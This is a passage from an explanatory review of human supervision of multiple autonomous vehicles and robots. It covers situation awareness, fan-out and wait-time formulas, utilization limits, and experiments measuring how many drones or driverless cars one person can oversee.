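
#### Does it hold for experts?

Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Those four give the lumberjack effect little support. In one, airline pilots did better at routine work with more automation, but in another, air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure. The other two, both very small, had military personnel supervise simulated drones and found no loss of situation awareness.

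Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the effect on professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Crews of nuclear plant operators followed a procedure in a full-scale simulator with different amounts of automated help. More automation did not make them worse at handling a fault, and it improved their situation awareness by the researchers' measure.

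Wickens and colleagues replied that the study wasn't a proper test, because the fault was in a valve and the software that helped the operators kept working. The awareness questions covered which readings were important, not what the readings were. The study had only eight crews and didn't measure routine performance for comparison with performance after the fault. The operators' own ratings did show the out-of-the-loop problems that the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning answered these points in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept to their conclusion. Wickens and colleagues accept that the evidence from complex work is still ambiguous.

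Both the vehicles and the supervisor's software can fail. If a vehicle breaks down while the software works correctly, more automation may well help. But the software can also be wrong about a working vehicle or fail to detect a faulty one. Trials that include only vehicle faults will therefore make heavy automation look safer than it is.

As supervisors become complacent in daily work, their approvals will probably get faster and more uniform over several weeks, and they will probably open the underlying images or readings less often. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove complacency, since the software's recommendations may usually be right.

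### What a remote supervisor can't sense

A remote supervisor gets only what the vehicle's sensors pick up and the network carries, whereas a driver can feel the wheels slip, hear a siren before the ambulance comes into view, and turn to look at a cyclist. Mutzenich's doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Royal Holloway, University of London, 2022), starts from the view that remote operators will inevitably have poorer situation awareness than someone in the vehicle.

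Showing a supervisor more of the scene can worsen their situation awareness. In one of Mutzenich's experiments, people watched driving videos and answered questions about them. They showed poorer situation awareness when the videos added a rear-view feed to the forward view, probably because the rear view took attention away from the road ahead. Giving a supervisor six camera feeds for each of eight vehicles would likely divert attention in the same way.

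Because of signal delay, the supervisor sees a slightly old scene on the screen, and the connection can also drop completely. Nickerson and Skiena consider a group of vehicles passing through a tunnel, where radio contact fails for a predictable time. One approach is to attend to other vehicles until the group comes out, which uses the supervisor's time well but means nobody can see an accident in the tunnel. The other is to space the vehicles so that one is always outside and close enough to relay signals from the rest.

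A supervisor who is missing information can seem to have poor judgement. If a vehicle often rejects a supervisor's advice because its sensors detect an obstacle, the supervisor may be reasoning well from information that omits the obstacle, which more training won't fix.

### How long it takes to catch up

Supervisors can't follow every system at once, so their performance depends partly on how quickly they can catch up on one they have lost track of. Nickerson and Skiena cite a study by Jean Scholtz and colleagues in which interventions in remote driving took 161 seconds on average. They warn against generalising from one study and note that better displays might shorten the time. But because the interventions took nearly three minutes, they doubt whether a supervisor can drive one vehicle remotely and keep monitoring the rest.

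The average combines different kinds of intervention and doesn't show how much of the time was spent understanding the situation. Scholtz (2004), in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, therefore treated the time to acquire situation awareness separately from the time to intervene, for each kind of intervention. The vehicles drove themselves through dry and wooded terrain with occasional help. Scholtz concluded that one operator could handle two vehicles in either terrain. An operator could also look after one vehicle while doing another job, but keeping that operator informed about the vehicle would be a problem.

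Two vehicles per supervisor is far below the numbers that companies quote today. Modern vehicles need help much less often, so one person can supervise more of them, but an unfamiliar scene still takes just as long to understand. It could even take longer, since the supervisor knows little about a vehicle that rarely requests help.

How quickly a supervisor decides what to do also depends on the display. Mutzenich compared showing all-round driving videos in a headset and on a screen. People using the headset decided what to do faster and more accurately. But a headset fills the wearer's view with one scene, so it would suit someone called in to help a single car more than someone who also has to watch seven others.

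The 15 to 30 minutes Bainbridge gives for plant operators is much longer than 161 seconds, probably because the operators were preparing to run a whole process for a shift. A supervisor who only has to choose between two routes round a parked lorry needs to know less. An organisation can measure its own figure by showing supervisors a vehicle they haven't been watching, repeatedly asking about its position, task and next move, and timing how long they take to answer correctly.

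That figure limits what a person can usefully do in an emergency. If a failure leaves several minutes, the supervisor has time to work out what is happening. Bainbridge argues that if it leaves only a few seconds, the machine must respond reliably by itself, and that if nobody can build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. In between, people can gain time with a well-practised first action, such as telling a vehicle to stop, before they understand the fault.

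### A failure among eight robots

Nickerson and Skiena distinguish checking vehicles one after another from keeping light, continuous attention on all of them, for example through an overview map. Sequential checks are easy to time.

Suppose a supervisor has eight delivery robots and looks at each for 20 seconds, including the time to switch. A full round takes 160 seconds, so the supervisor starts with robot 1 and returns to it at 2:40. At 4:00, just as the supervisor finishes with robot 4, robot 5 stops and asks for help. If helping it takes 161 seconds, the average in the remote-driving study, the supervisor is free again at 6:41. The table shows how long it has been since the supervisor last looked at each robot.

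| Robot | Last look before the failure ended | Age of the picture when robot 5 fails (4:00) | Age of the picture when the supervisor is free (6:41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3:00 | 60 seconds | 221 seconds |
| 2 | 3:20 | 40 seconds | 201 seconds |
| 3 | 3:40 | 20 seconds | 181 seconds |
| 4 | 4:00 | 0 seconds | 161 seconds |
| 5 | 1:40 | 140 seconds | Current |
| 6 | 2:00 | 120 seconds | 281 seconds |
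| 7 | 2:20 | 100 seconds | 261 seconds |
| 8 | 2:40 | 80 seconds | 241 seconds |

Robot 5 was next to be checked, so the supervisor's information about it was older than for the other seven. If it had left its planned route at 1:45 to avoid roadworks, the supervisor would still think it was on that route and might send it back towards them.

The failure also delays checks on the other seven robots. At 6:41 the supervisor moves on to robot 6, then to 7, 8 and the rest. By the time the supervisor reaches each one, it has gone unchecked for 281 seconds, twice the 140 seconds of a normal round. If robot 6 got into difficulty at 2:05 without raising an alarm, nobody would notice for more than four and a half minutes. The time between a robot needing help and the supervisor noticing counts as wait time, which reduces the number of systems one person can handle.

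An overview map would help a supervisor notice some of these problems, though probably fewer than its designer expects. In the experiment by Parasuraman's team, participants missed most of the changes on the map even though it was on the screen throughout.

If the supervisor looks at each robot for only 10 seconds, the normal gap between looks at the same robot falls to 70 seconds. The supervisor's information is then more recent, but there is less time to work out where each robot is heading. Looking longer at the robots most likely to need help would be a better use of the same time, provided that somebody can predict which ones those are.

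### Too much to do and too little

Overload and underload can lead to the same mistake. A supervisor may respond late to a stopped robot because they were busy with another robot, or because nothing had happened for 40 minutes. The two problems have opposite remedies, so an organisation needs to know which one it has.

If most mistakes happen in busy periods, the supervisor needs fewer vehicles, or software that takes over some of the work. Removing more work is likely to make mistakes worse if most of them follow quiet periods, when the supervisor instead needs something useful to do, shorter watches or more practice. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator time where that isn't practical. She warns against making the automation fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

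Average workload can hide both idleness and overload. A supervisor who is idle for 50 minutes and swamped for 10 has a comfortable average but suffers from both. This commonly happens when an organization automates routine requests and fills the time saved by assigning the supervisor more robots. The supervisor then has long quiet spells, less practice, and more robots that can fail together.

Automation that adjusts to the supervisor's state is one way to avoid the conflict. In their second experiment, again with 16 participants, Parasuraman's team provided software that identified targets from the air. In some missions it came on halfway through for everyone, and in others it came on at that point only for participants who had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map so far. Both arrangements improved change detection and situation awareness and lowered workload compared with no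 help. The version that depended on performance improved change detection and lowered workload more than the other.

The reason for that advantage isn't clear. The researchers report that the software came on in 60 of the 64 missions in which its activation depended on performance, so participants got nearly the same help at nearly the same time under both arrangements. The experiment is good evidence that having software take over a task can free attention for the map, but weak evidence for tying that help to performance.

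It also dealt only with overload. An arrangement that dealt with idleness too would have to give work back when the supervisor has been idle for too long, and take it away again before the next rush. With delivery robots, the supervisor might plan routes by hand in quiet periods and leave them to the software as soon as two robots need help. The supervisor would also have to keep track of each handover, so the screen would have to show clearly whether the supervisor or the software is planning the routes.

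## Calculating how many systems one person can supervise

The number of systems one person can supervise depends largely on three times: how long each system runs well without help, how long it waits for help, and how long the supervisor takes to help it. Engineers combine these times in a simple formula for the upper limit, called fan-out. The result changes a great deal depending on whether the formula includes waiting time.

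### The basic formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with what happens to a robot when nobody attends to it. Their example is a simple robot that drives in one direction until it meets a tree or a rock, and then stops. Its progress on any one trip is steady and then drops to zero, but the average over many trips declines gradually because the obstacles are at different distances.

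Somebody then has to choose the lowest acceptable level of performance. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot can go without attention before its average performance falls below that level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring performance back up.

Suppose a survey drone has a neglect time of 600 seconds and an interaction time of 80 seconds. Each full cycle lasts 680 seconds and takes up 80 seconds of the supervisor's time, or about 12 percent. At that rate, 8.5 drones would take up all of it. In general, each system uses a share IT/(NT + IT) of the supervisor's time, and fan-out (FO) is one divided by that share:

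FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

The 1 stands for the system the supervisor is helping while the others run unattended. A vehicle that someone steers continuously by remote control has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is 1.

The formula holds only if the systems are identical, so that one pair of times describes them all, and independent of one another. If two robots are pushing a box together, one may need help because of what the other has just done, however long it could have run alone. Requests must also arrive one at a time, and the supervisor must notice each one immediately and be free to answer it. In practice, requests overlap and supervisors miss some of them, so the result is an upper limit rather than a recommended number.

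Some ways of raising the fan-out bring no real benefit. Accepting poorer performance lengthens the neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down does too, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A manufacturer could nearly double the fan-out by halving the speed, but the fleet would get no more done. More capable robots don't always help either. A robot that took its instructions in formal logic might run alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could use up all the time saved.

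### Measuring the two times

Neglect time depends on the supervisor as well as the machine. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it without a supervisor. They put simulated robots at random points in a maze, gave them random goals and timed them until they stopped making progress. The times were consistently longer than in real use, where people steered robots away from dead ends before they got stuck, and often gave them short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones.

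Olsen and Wood had more success with activity time, the time from one command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. Dividing activity time by interaction time also gives fan-out. If a robot keeps working while the supervisor instructs it, its activity time is NT + IT and the two formulas agree.

Interaction time is harder to measure because most of it is spent thinking, so Olsen and Wood calculated it indirectly. They gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, counted how many were active on average, and divided the activity time by that number. If the formula is right, robots with the same controls should have the same interaction time, however capable they are. Eight people raced each other for prizes with three types of robot. The average number of active robots rose from 1.46 with the simplest type to 5.11 with the most capable, while the calculated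 interaction time barely changed.

### Adding the time spent waiting

A system in trouble often has to wait for help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, distinguish two reasons. The supervisor may be busy with another system, so that the request joins a queue, or may have lost situation awareness and not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of delay together as wait time (WT) and include it in the formula:

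FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

This treats waiting as if it made each interaction longer, but a supervisor who hasn't noticed a problem spends no time on it. And while drone 2 waits in the queue, the supervisor is helping drone 1, so the same seconds count twice, once as waiting and once as interaction.

The corrected figure makes more sense as a description of the systems. The basic formula gives the number of systems at which, on average, one is getting help at any moment. The corrected formula gives the number at which, on average, one is either getting help or waiting for it. An organisation could accept more systems than this if it can tolerate two drones in trouble at once, but would need far fewer if it can hardly ever tolerate any.

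### The experiment with four strike drones

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Each of 12 participants supervised four drones that flew their planned routes by themselves. Participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened, made sure each drone reached its targets within set periods, and answered questions from a simulated commander. In three of the four versions, they also told the drones when to arm and fire. Nine participants had experience as pilots, but none had operated drones in service.

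After 90 to 120 minutes of training, everyone completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13. Three people worked with each of four kinds of decision support:

- The manual version was a table of text with target times, expected arrivals and the next action due.
- The passive version showed the same information as coloured timelines reaching 15 minutes ahead.
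- The active version added an algorithm to the timelines. It highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended a remedy, such as moving the time of an attack.
- The superactive version used the plain timelines with management by exception, giving participants 30 seconds to veto arming or firing.

Participants took 81.5 seconds on average to help a drone in trouble, from selecting it to sending it a solution. Drones waited an average of 35.0 seconds in the queue and 263.7 seconds when the participant had not noticed the problem. For example, some participants forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area.

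Cummings and Mitchell don't state whether these times are averages per event or per session, so the proportions are more informative than the lengths. If interaction time also counts as waiting, because the drone is still in trouble, lost awareness accounted for 63 percent of all waiting at low workload and 72 percent at high workload.

Including the waits in the calculation lowered the fan-out for the busier session by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the decision support. It fell by 36 percent even under management by exception, in which the drones no longer had to wait for an order to fire but participants still had to notice when a route or a plan had stopped working.

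#### Why the scheduling aid backfired

In the busier session, users of the active version left problems unnoticed for significantly longer than people working by exception did. Their drones also spent more time in the queue, about as much as the drones of people with only a table of text. Cummings and Mitchell had expected few unnoticed problems with the active version, because it would keep people involved with the drones.

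Whenever these participants had a free moment, they worked on the bottlenecks the algorithm predicted. The algorithm solved one conflict at a time, so following its advice sometimes created another. Moving one attack usually changed the drone's arrival times at all its later targets, and the commander could refuse the change. Participants kept adjusting the schedule to prevent problems that were still minutes away, and missed drones that needed help immediately. Most queueing came late in the session, when participants had to make several difficult replans at once.

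An aid that checked each recommendation against the whole schedule, and held it back while any drone needed help, might avoid this.

#### How strong the evidence is

With three people per version, one slow or distracted participant could change a group's average considerably. The unnoticed waits varied widely, with a standard deviation of 239.7 seconds. The type of decision support had no significant overall effect on these waits (p = 0.144), so the ranking of the four versions is unreliable. The effect of workload is better supported, because both the queues and the unnoticed waits were significantly longer with 13 replanning events than with seven.

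The study also inferred lost awareness from inactivity. If a drone needed help and the participant was doing nothing else, the study counted that time as a failure to notice, even if the participant was thinking about the problem before clicking on the drone.

Every participant supervised four drones, so the experiment did not test how many a person could manage. The falls of 36 and 67 percent are differences between two calculations.

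### A worked example

The table combines rounded times from this experiment with the invented neglect time of 600 seconds, so it illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't describe a real fleet. Times are in seconds.

| Case | Neglect time | Interaction time | Wait in queue | Unnoticed wait | Systems per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 600 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Both waits included | 600 | 80 | 35 | 264 | 2.6 |
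| Unnoticed wait halved | 600 | 80 | 35 | 132 | 3.4 |
| Queue removed | 600 | 80 | 0 | 264 | 2.7 |
| Interaction time halved | 600 | 40 | 35 | 264 | 2.8 |
| Neglect time doubled | 1,200 | 80 | 35 | 264 | 4.2 |

Halving the time a drone waits before the operator notices it needs help raises capacity more than removing the queue or halving the interaction time. With times like these, a display that clearly showed which drone was in trouble would help more than a faster command menu.

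Doubling the neglect time raises capacity most, but the table holds the other times constant. Those times may change, because supervisors know less about drones that rarely need help.

The waits also depend on how many systems the supervisor has, and they probably get longer as that number grows. Cummings and Mitchell measured them with four drones, so an organisation that plans to give each supervisor six should measure the waits with about six.

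### Utilization and the 70 percent line

Utilization is the share of time a supervisor is busy with tasks. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when their utilization was above 70 percent. Most planners would therefore want to stay below that figure, but a supervisor whose fleet matches the basic fan-out has a utilization of 100 percent.

For *N* identical systems, utilization is *N* × IT/(NT + IT), if helping them is the supervisor's only work. In the example, five drones give 59 percent and six give 71 percent. Keeping utilization at or below 70 percent therefore reduces the limit from eight drones to five, before any allowance for waiting. Time spent checking drones between requests, or answering a commander, would reduce it further.

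Spare time can also improve results directly. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, simulated a supervisor who could handle at most 10 robots. Total work was highest with about half that number, because the supervisor could use the spare time to help each robot before its performance fell to the minimum. The best amount of spare time depends on the simulation's settings, so the result supports leaving some slack but doesn't show how much.

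Low utilization doesn't prove that a supervisor is coping. A supervisor who fails to notice a problem spends no time on it, so lost awareness lowers utilization. Averages also hide periods when several requests arrive together. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person helping 10 robots as they learn physical tasks would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task. By the same arithmetic, one person could supervise about 117 robots on the least demanding task before being busy all the time. The paper warns that such averages don't limit how many alerts occur at once or how long a robot waits, so staffing has to address both.

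### Switching costs and mixed fleets

Operators spend part of each interaction switching between systems. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot to attend to, regaining awareness of its situation, working out what to do, and giving the command. The first two should take longer as the number of robots grows.

Their results fit this. When they slowed down one type of robot, people kept an average of 4.44 of them active instead of 1.62, and the calculated interaction time was about 40 percent longer, even though the controls had not changed. A company that times its supervisors with one or two robots is therefore likely to underestimate how long each interaction will take with eight.

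If a measured interaction time of 80 seconds left out 20 seconds of reorientation, the basic fan-out in the example would fall from 8.5 to 7. But if timing started when the supervisor selected the drone, the 80 seconds already include most of the reorientation, and adding it would count it twice. Cummings and Mitchell could not separate reorientation from the rest of the interaction, because their software recorded clicks and cursor movements, which don't show when a person has understood the situation.

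#### Different tasks

Most supervisors handle several kinds of request, which take different amounts of time. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) give an example for drones that inspect buildings. Approving a take-off after charging took about 5 seconds, taking manual control after a warning 38 seconds, and replanning a route 51 seconds. Each drone needed take-off approval about every 526 seconds, manual control about every 1,050 seconds, and replanning also about every 1,050 seconds.

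Weighted by how often they occur, these times average 24.8 seconds per interaction, and 263 seconds pass between one request from a drone and the next. Dividing 263 by 24.8 gives a fan-out of 10.6. Xu and colleagues call this an upper bound, partly because real flights would add signal delays and poor video. It was probably too high even in the simulation, where six pilots' scores for awareness of drone status fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with 10.

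#### Different vehicles

For a fleet with different kinds of vehicle, the planner adds up each vehicle's share of the supervisor's time instead of dividing by a single share. Each survey drone in the example takes 12 percent. A ground robot with a neglect time of 200 seconds and an interaction time of 50 seconds takes 20 percent. Three drones and two robots would take about 75 percent, which is over the warning line.

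The calculation doesn't include the effort of switching between different kinds of work, which may be considerable. In an experiment by Whetten and colleagues, pairs of people shared six robots that searched buildings for bombs and eight that cleared mines outdoors. The more one partner specialised in the mine-clearing robots, the more mines the pair found (a correlation of 0.89). Specialising may have helped for other reasons too, but an organisation with two kinds of vehicle and two supervisors could try giving each supervisor one kind.

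### Predicting performance instead of one number

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested whether fan-out formulas could find the best team size. Twelve people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze before it blew up. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots left inside. Teams of four to six robots scored highest.

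The basic formula gave higher answers when people had more robots during the measurements. Interaction time hardly changed with team size, but neglect time rose sharply. People with two robots kept adjusting the robots' routes, which shortened neglect time, while people with eight sent them deeper into the maze and left them alone for longer. A company that measured neglect time in a trial with two robots would therefore have set its limit on robots per person too low.

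Including wait times made the estimates more consistent, but all of them were below the best team size. Another method (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005, *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*) also accounts for how well each robot performs during interaction and neglect. It put the limit at five robots when the measurements came from teams of six, and at three otherwise. None of the four methods that Crandall and Cummings compared gave the right answer for every set of measurements.

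#### Simulating the whole team

They then built a simulation that predicts the results for each team size. It combines four things recorded in real sessions:

- what a robot does while the supervisor is helping it
- what it does when left alone
- how long the supervisor takes to choose the next robot
- which robot the supervisor chooses

The program picks a recorded choosing time, then a robot, then an interaction, while the other robots behave as they would unattended. It repeats this until the eight minutes are over. Averaging thousands of runs gives the expected number of objects collected and robots lost. Because the program uses the full range of recorded times, it can reproduce moments when several robots need help at once, which a formula based on averages can't. The predictions followed the real results, but were less accurate for team sizes far from the one that supplied the data.

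Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, used such a simulation to predict the effects of design changes in a similar task. They built the model from the sessions of the 16 participants, out of 64, who worked without decision support. The others had a tool that helped them identify objects, vehicles that chose their own destinations unless the operator intervened, or both.

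Most of the predictions fell within the 95 percent confidence intervals of the real results. The researchers had measured separately how much time the identification tool saved, so the model did not have to predict that.

The model's largest error was for teams of two vehicles that chose their own destinations. It predicted that participants would lose fewer vehicles, but they lost more, although the increase was not statistically significant. Crandall and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the vehicles too much, an effect the model doesn't include.

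Predictions like these are more useful to a buyer than a single limit on the number of vehicles. With both improvements, the model predicted a score 16 percent higher for two vehicles and 59 percent higher for eight. If losing one of the improved vehicles cost twice as much, the predicted gains would still be 9 and 36 percent.

#### When the supervisor's behaviour changes

The model is less reliable when a design change affects how people work. Crandall and Cummings (2008), in a project report also called *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, used it to work out which of eight vehicles a supervisor should help next. When the computer made this choice, each interaction took about 1.6 seconds longer, apparently because people had to find out what was happening with a vehicle they had not picked. The model did not include this delay, so it overestimated how many objects would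 be collected. Its predictions fitted the results when the longer interaction times were used.

The same report shows that people don't necessarily recognise their limit. When participants in the earlier study had eight vehicles, they sent more than six into the maze on average in the first minute, although scores were highest with four to six. An organisation therefore can't assign a large fleet and expect supervisors to leave the extra vehicles idle.

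### What the formula can and can't justify

Fan-out is most useful for ruling plans out. With a neglect time of 600 seconds and an interaction time of 80 seconds, 12 drones would need 141 percent of the supervisor's time. Training could make that plan work only by changing one of those times. The formula is also a quick way to compare two designs if both are measured on the same task with the same number of systems.

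A ratio below the limit may still be unsafe. One person supervising six drones is within the basic limit of 8.5, but two of the drones may need urgent help in the same minute. The formula also doesn't apply to swarms or to pools of remote staff like Waymo's, because in these cases no single person supervises a fixed set of independent vehicles.

The formula also doesn't account for whether the supervisor's decisions are right. Crandall and Cummings noted in 2007 that a shorter interaction isn't always better. A supervisor who approved every proposal after two seconds without reading it would have a fan-out of 301 in the example. Interaction times should therefore come from trials in which somebody also checks the decisions, and should include the time spent correcting wrong ones.

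## Testing the number with people

A calculated ratio is based on average times, so an organisation should check it by having people supervise that many systems and recording what they notice, miss and do. The choice of measures matters as much as the number of systems, because a supervisor can feel well informed and respond quickly yet miss the one vehicle that needs help.

### What each measure catches and misses

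Suppose a company has calculated that one person can supervise five survey drones and wants to check that number in a simulator. It can test what the supervisors know, ask them how the work felt, or count what they do.

#### Stopping the task to ask questions

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what supervisors know when they can't look it up. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a random moment, hides the screens and asks questions with known answers. With survey drones, the experimenter might ask where drone 3 is (perception), whether it has enough battery to get home (understanding) and which drone will need help next (projection).

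A NASA test plan, Chancey and Politowicz's *Interruptions in Multi-Vehicle Supervision* (2024), shows what researchers have to decide when designing such a test. In the plan, pilots and qualified drone operators watch 10-minute recordings of two or four electric aircraft while a memory task interrupts them. The recording stops three times for 75 seconds of questions about details such as each aircraft's altitude, heading and next sector. It never stops in the first three minutes, so people have time to understand the situation.

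Participants also say how confident they are in each answer. This separates supervisors who know they have lost track of an aircraft, and will probably check before acting, from those who are confidently wrong.

Freezing is impossible with real aircraft in the air, and it gives the supervisor a break from the task. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) cites the need to pause as one reason researchers are looking for other measures, such as signals from the body. SAGAT also partly tests memory. A supervisor who can't recall drone 3's altitude may still know where to find it, so a wrong answer matters most when the supervisor would have had no reason to look up the fact.

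#### Asking for ratings

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that people fill in after the task. They rate how demanding the situation was, how much attention they had to give it, and how well they understood it. It is quick and doesn't interrupt the task, but people's ratings can't account for problems they never noticed. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison which found that SAGAT captured how accurate people's knowledge was, while SART was more closely associated with their confidence.

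The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures workload by asking people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. A single rating at the end of a session can hide a short period of overload. A low rating may come from someone who was coping well or from someone who missed most of what happened.

Workload is still worth measuring alongside awareness, because a supervisor who scores well on awareness but is already working at full capacity has no room for extra work on a busier day. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that situation awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload rose in a simulated inspection task with uncrewed vehicles.

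#### Counting what supervisors do

Detection time is the time from the start of a problem to the supervisor's first response. The average covers only the problems that the supervisor detected, which can make a poor supervisor look good. Suppose two people each face 10 problems. One notices five, after an average of eight seconds, and the other notices all 10, after an average of 15 seconds. The first has the better detection time but missed half the problems. A more useful figure is the share of all problems noticed before it was too late to help.

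The company also has to count missed problems and needless interventions together, because an operator could bring the first count to zero by intervening every time a drone slows down, or the second to zero by never intervening. Needless interventions are harder to count because the tester must know what the drone would have done if left alone. A simulator can run the same scene again without the intervention, which is rarely possible in live service.

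As with interaction times, somebody also has to check the decisions themselves, ideally without knowing how many drones the supervisor had at the time.

### Why one awareness score can mislead

Wang and colleagues' experiment at Cranfield University in England shows that a single score can hide information. Eighteen students and research staff each monitored one vehicle at a time, a simulated driverless car in some trials and a drone in others. After about 10 seconds, up to three other vehicles converged on it at nearly the same time. Participants said how many were coming, from where and in what order, then filled in the SART and NASA-TLX questionnaires.

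They did this with screens alone, with a vest that vibrated to show the direction of each approaching vehicle, and with both. The screens were blank when they had only the vest.

SART's overall score is the sum of the ratings on three questions about understanding and four about supply (the attention a person has available), minus the sum of the ratings on three questions about demand. The table gives averages for four of the six combinations. Its figures for understanding, supply and demand are averages per question.

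| Vehicle and display | Demand | Supply | Understanding | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, screens only | 3.90 | 4.50 | 4.99 | 21.3 |
| Drone, screens only | 5.76 | 5.09 | 4.30 | 16.0 |
| Drone, vest only | 4.67 | 5.17 | 4.95 | 21.5 |
| Drone, screens and vest | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.09 | 21.5 |

With screens only, the overall score was 5.3 points lower for the drone than for the car. Higher demand lowered the score by 5.6 points and poorer understanding by another 2.1, while people's greater attention raised it by 2.4. Most of the drop came from the task being harder. A manager who saw only the total might conclude that people understood far less about the drone, and redesign the display when people mainly needed fewer things to watch.

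The last two rows have the same total because people with both displays rated their understanding higher but also found the task more demanding. Across cars and drones together, having both displays significantly improved understanding compared with screens alone, a large effect (Hedges' g = 0.86). The vest alone raised the overall score but did not significantly improve understanding (g = 0.48, p = 0.092).

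The demand ratings also overlap with workload, correlating with the NASA-TLX at between 0.55 and 0.90 in all six combinations. An organisation that reports an overall SART score next to a workload score is therefore partly reporting workload twice. Understanding is the part of SART closest to what a supervisor needs for a good decision, so it is worth reporting separately.

The understanding score is also a self-rating. People rated their overall awareness higher with blank screens and a vibrating vest than with four camera views. They may have known more, since the vest directly signalled where each hazard was, but Wang and colleagues analysed the ratings and not the accuracy of what people reported. The drone scene also had 14 possible hazard positions, against eight for the car, so the experiment can't show that drones are harder to monitor in general. Because everyone watched one vehicle,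 it also can't show how many vehicles one person can supervise.

### Watching three to nine driverless cars

Estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise range from two to 12, partly because most experiments combine watching the vehicles with fixing their problems. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (Bogg and Birrell, 2025) tested only the watching, in an experiment at Coventry University. Twenty-four people watched simulated driverless cars in a suburban setting modelled on Coventry. When a car seemed to need help, they handed it to a separate remote operator and went on watching. The experiment therefore measured a different quantity from fan-out, which includes the time spent helping.

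A second paper on the experiment, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), describes the set-up. Each person did four 15-minute trials, with three, five, seven and nine cars. Each car appeared as a video on a shared 50-inch screen, with a timer that ran whenever the car stood still and a short message giving its reason for stopping. The video's border turned amber after the car had been stopped for 10 seconds, and red if the car could not determine whether it would be able to move again.

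Most stops were ordinary, such as at traffic lights, and the average stop lasted about 20 seconds. Roughly once every 10 minutes, each car also made a longer stop meant to tempt the viewer to call for help. The car might request assistance, stay put after the light turned green, get blocked at a junction, or stop with no reason given.

Situation awareness was highest with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. People with three cars tended to micromanage them. They often misjudged which situations needed a person and handed over cars unnecessarily. This suggests that fewer vehicles don't always mean better supervision. With three cars, people have time to watch each stop from beginning to end and start worrying about it.

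According to Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), participants took 13 seconds on average to respond. With nine cars, one of the longer stops came about every 67 seconds, so responding to them would have filled only about a fifth of the supervisor's time, far below the 70 percent utilization at which other studies found problems. Any difficulty with nine cars probably came from keeping track of nine scenes, which a calculation based on response times would leave out.

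#### What happened with nine cars

The published accounts differ on how well people managed nine cars. The paper's abstract reports that people could temporarily manage surges of up to nine without a significant drop in performance. The university's press release reports that performance "dropped considerably" at nine and puts the safe limit at five. Neither gives the size of the drop.

Both statements can be true, because a drop can be large enough to worry about without being statistically significant. Bogg and Birrell chose the number of participants to give an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of f = 0.25, which means that the average scores for the four fleet sizes spread about a quarter as widely as individual scores do. The experiment would be more likely to miss a smaller effect. The two statements may also refer to different measures, since awareness was best at five cars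 but monitoring stayed good up to seven.

The word "surges" could also mislead, because each trial kept the same number of cars throughout. People coped with nine cars for 15 minutes when they had nine from the start. A supervisor with five cars who suddenly takes over four more from a colleague has to learn what the new ones are doing while the first five keep moving, and may do worse.

The videos also shrank as the number of cars grew, and with nine cars each had a third of the area it had with three, so the smaller size could explain part of any drop in performance. Five to seven cars seems a reasonable starting point for people who only watch. It seems sensible to allow nine for a few minutes at most until a test of real surges supports more.

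The participants were experienced drivers with little practice at monitoring. Trained staff might manage more cars, or might become complacent in ways that would not show up in an hour of trials.

#### Why people called for help too soon

The second paper reports clearer effects. In each trial, the usual amber border did not appear at one car's final stop, even though the car stood still for much longer than 10 seconds. People intervened more often without the border, both when the stop was meant to prompt a call (Z = −2.858, p = 0.004) and when they should have left the car alone (Z = −3.166, p = 0.002). The researchers had expected them to miss more problems.

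Dividing each Z value by the square root of the number of participants, a common way to estimate effect size, gives about 0.58 and 0.65, which are large effects. These estimates rest on few events. Each person met only two unmarked stops of each kind, always at the end of a car's run.

Bogg and Birrell suggest that the amber border reassured people that the car had registered the delay, and that without it the wait seemed unresolved and calling for help felt more responsible than doing nothing. The longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to intervene (r = 0.83). More than half of the needless interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. Viewers could not see the passengers and had no way of knowing whether they were all right.

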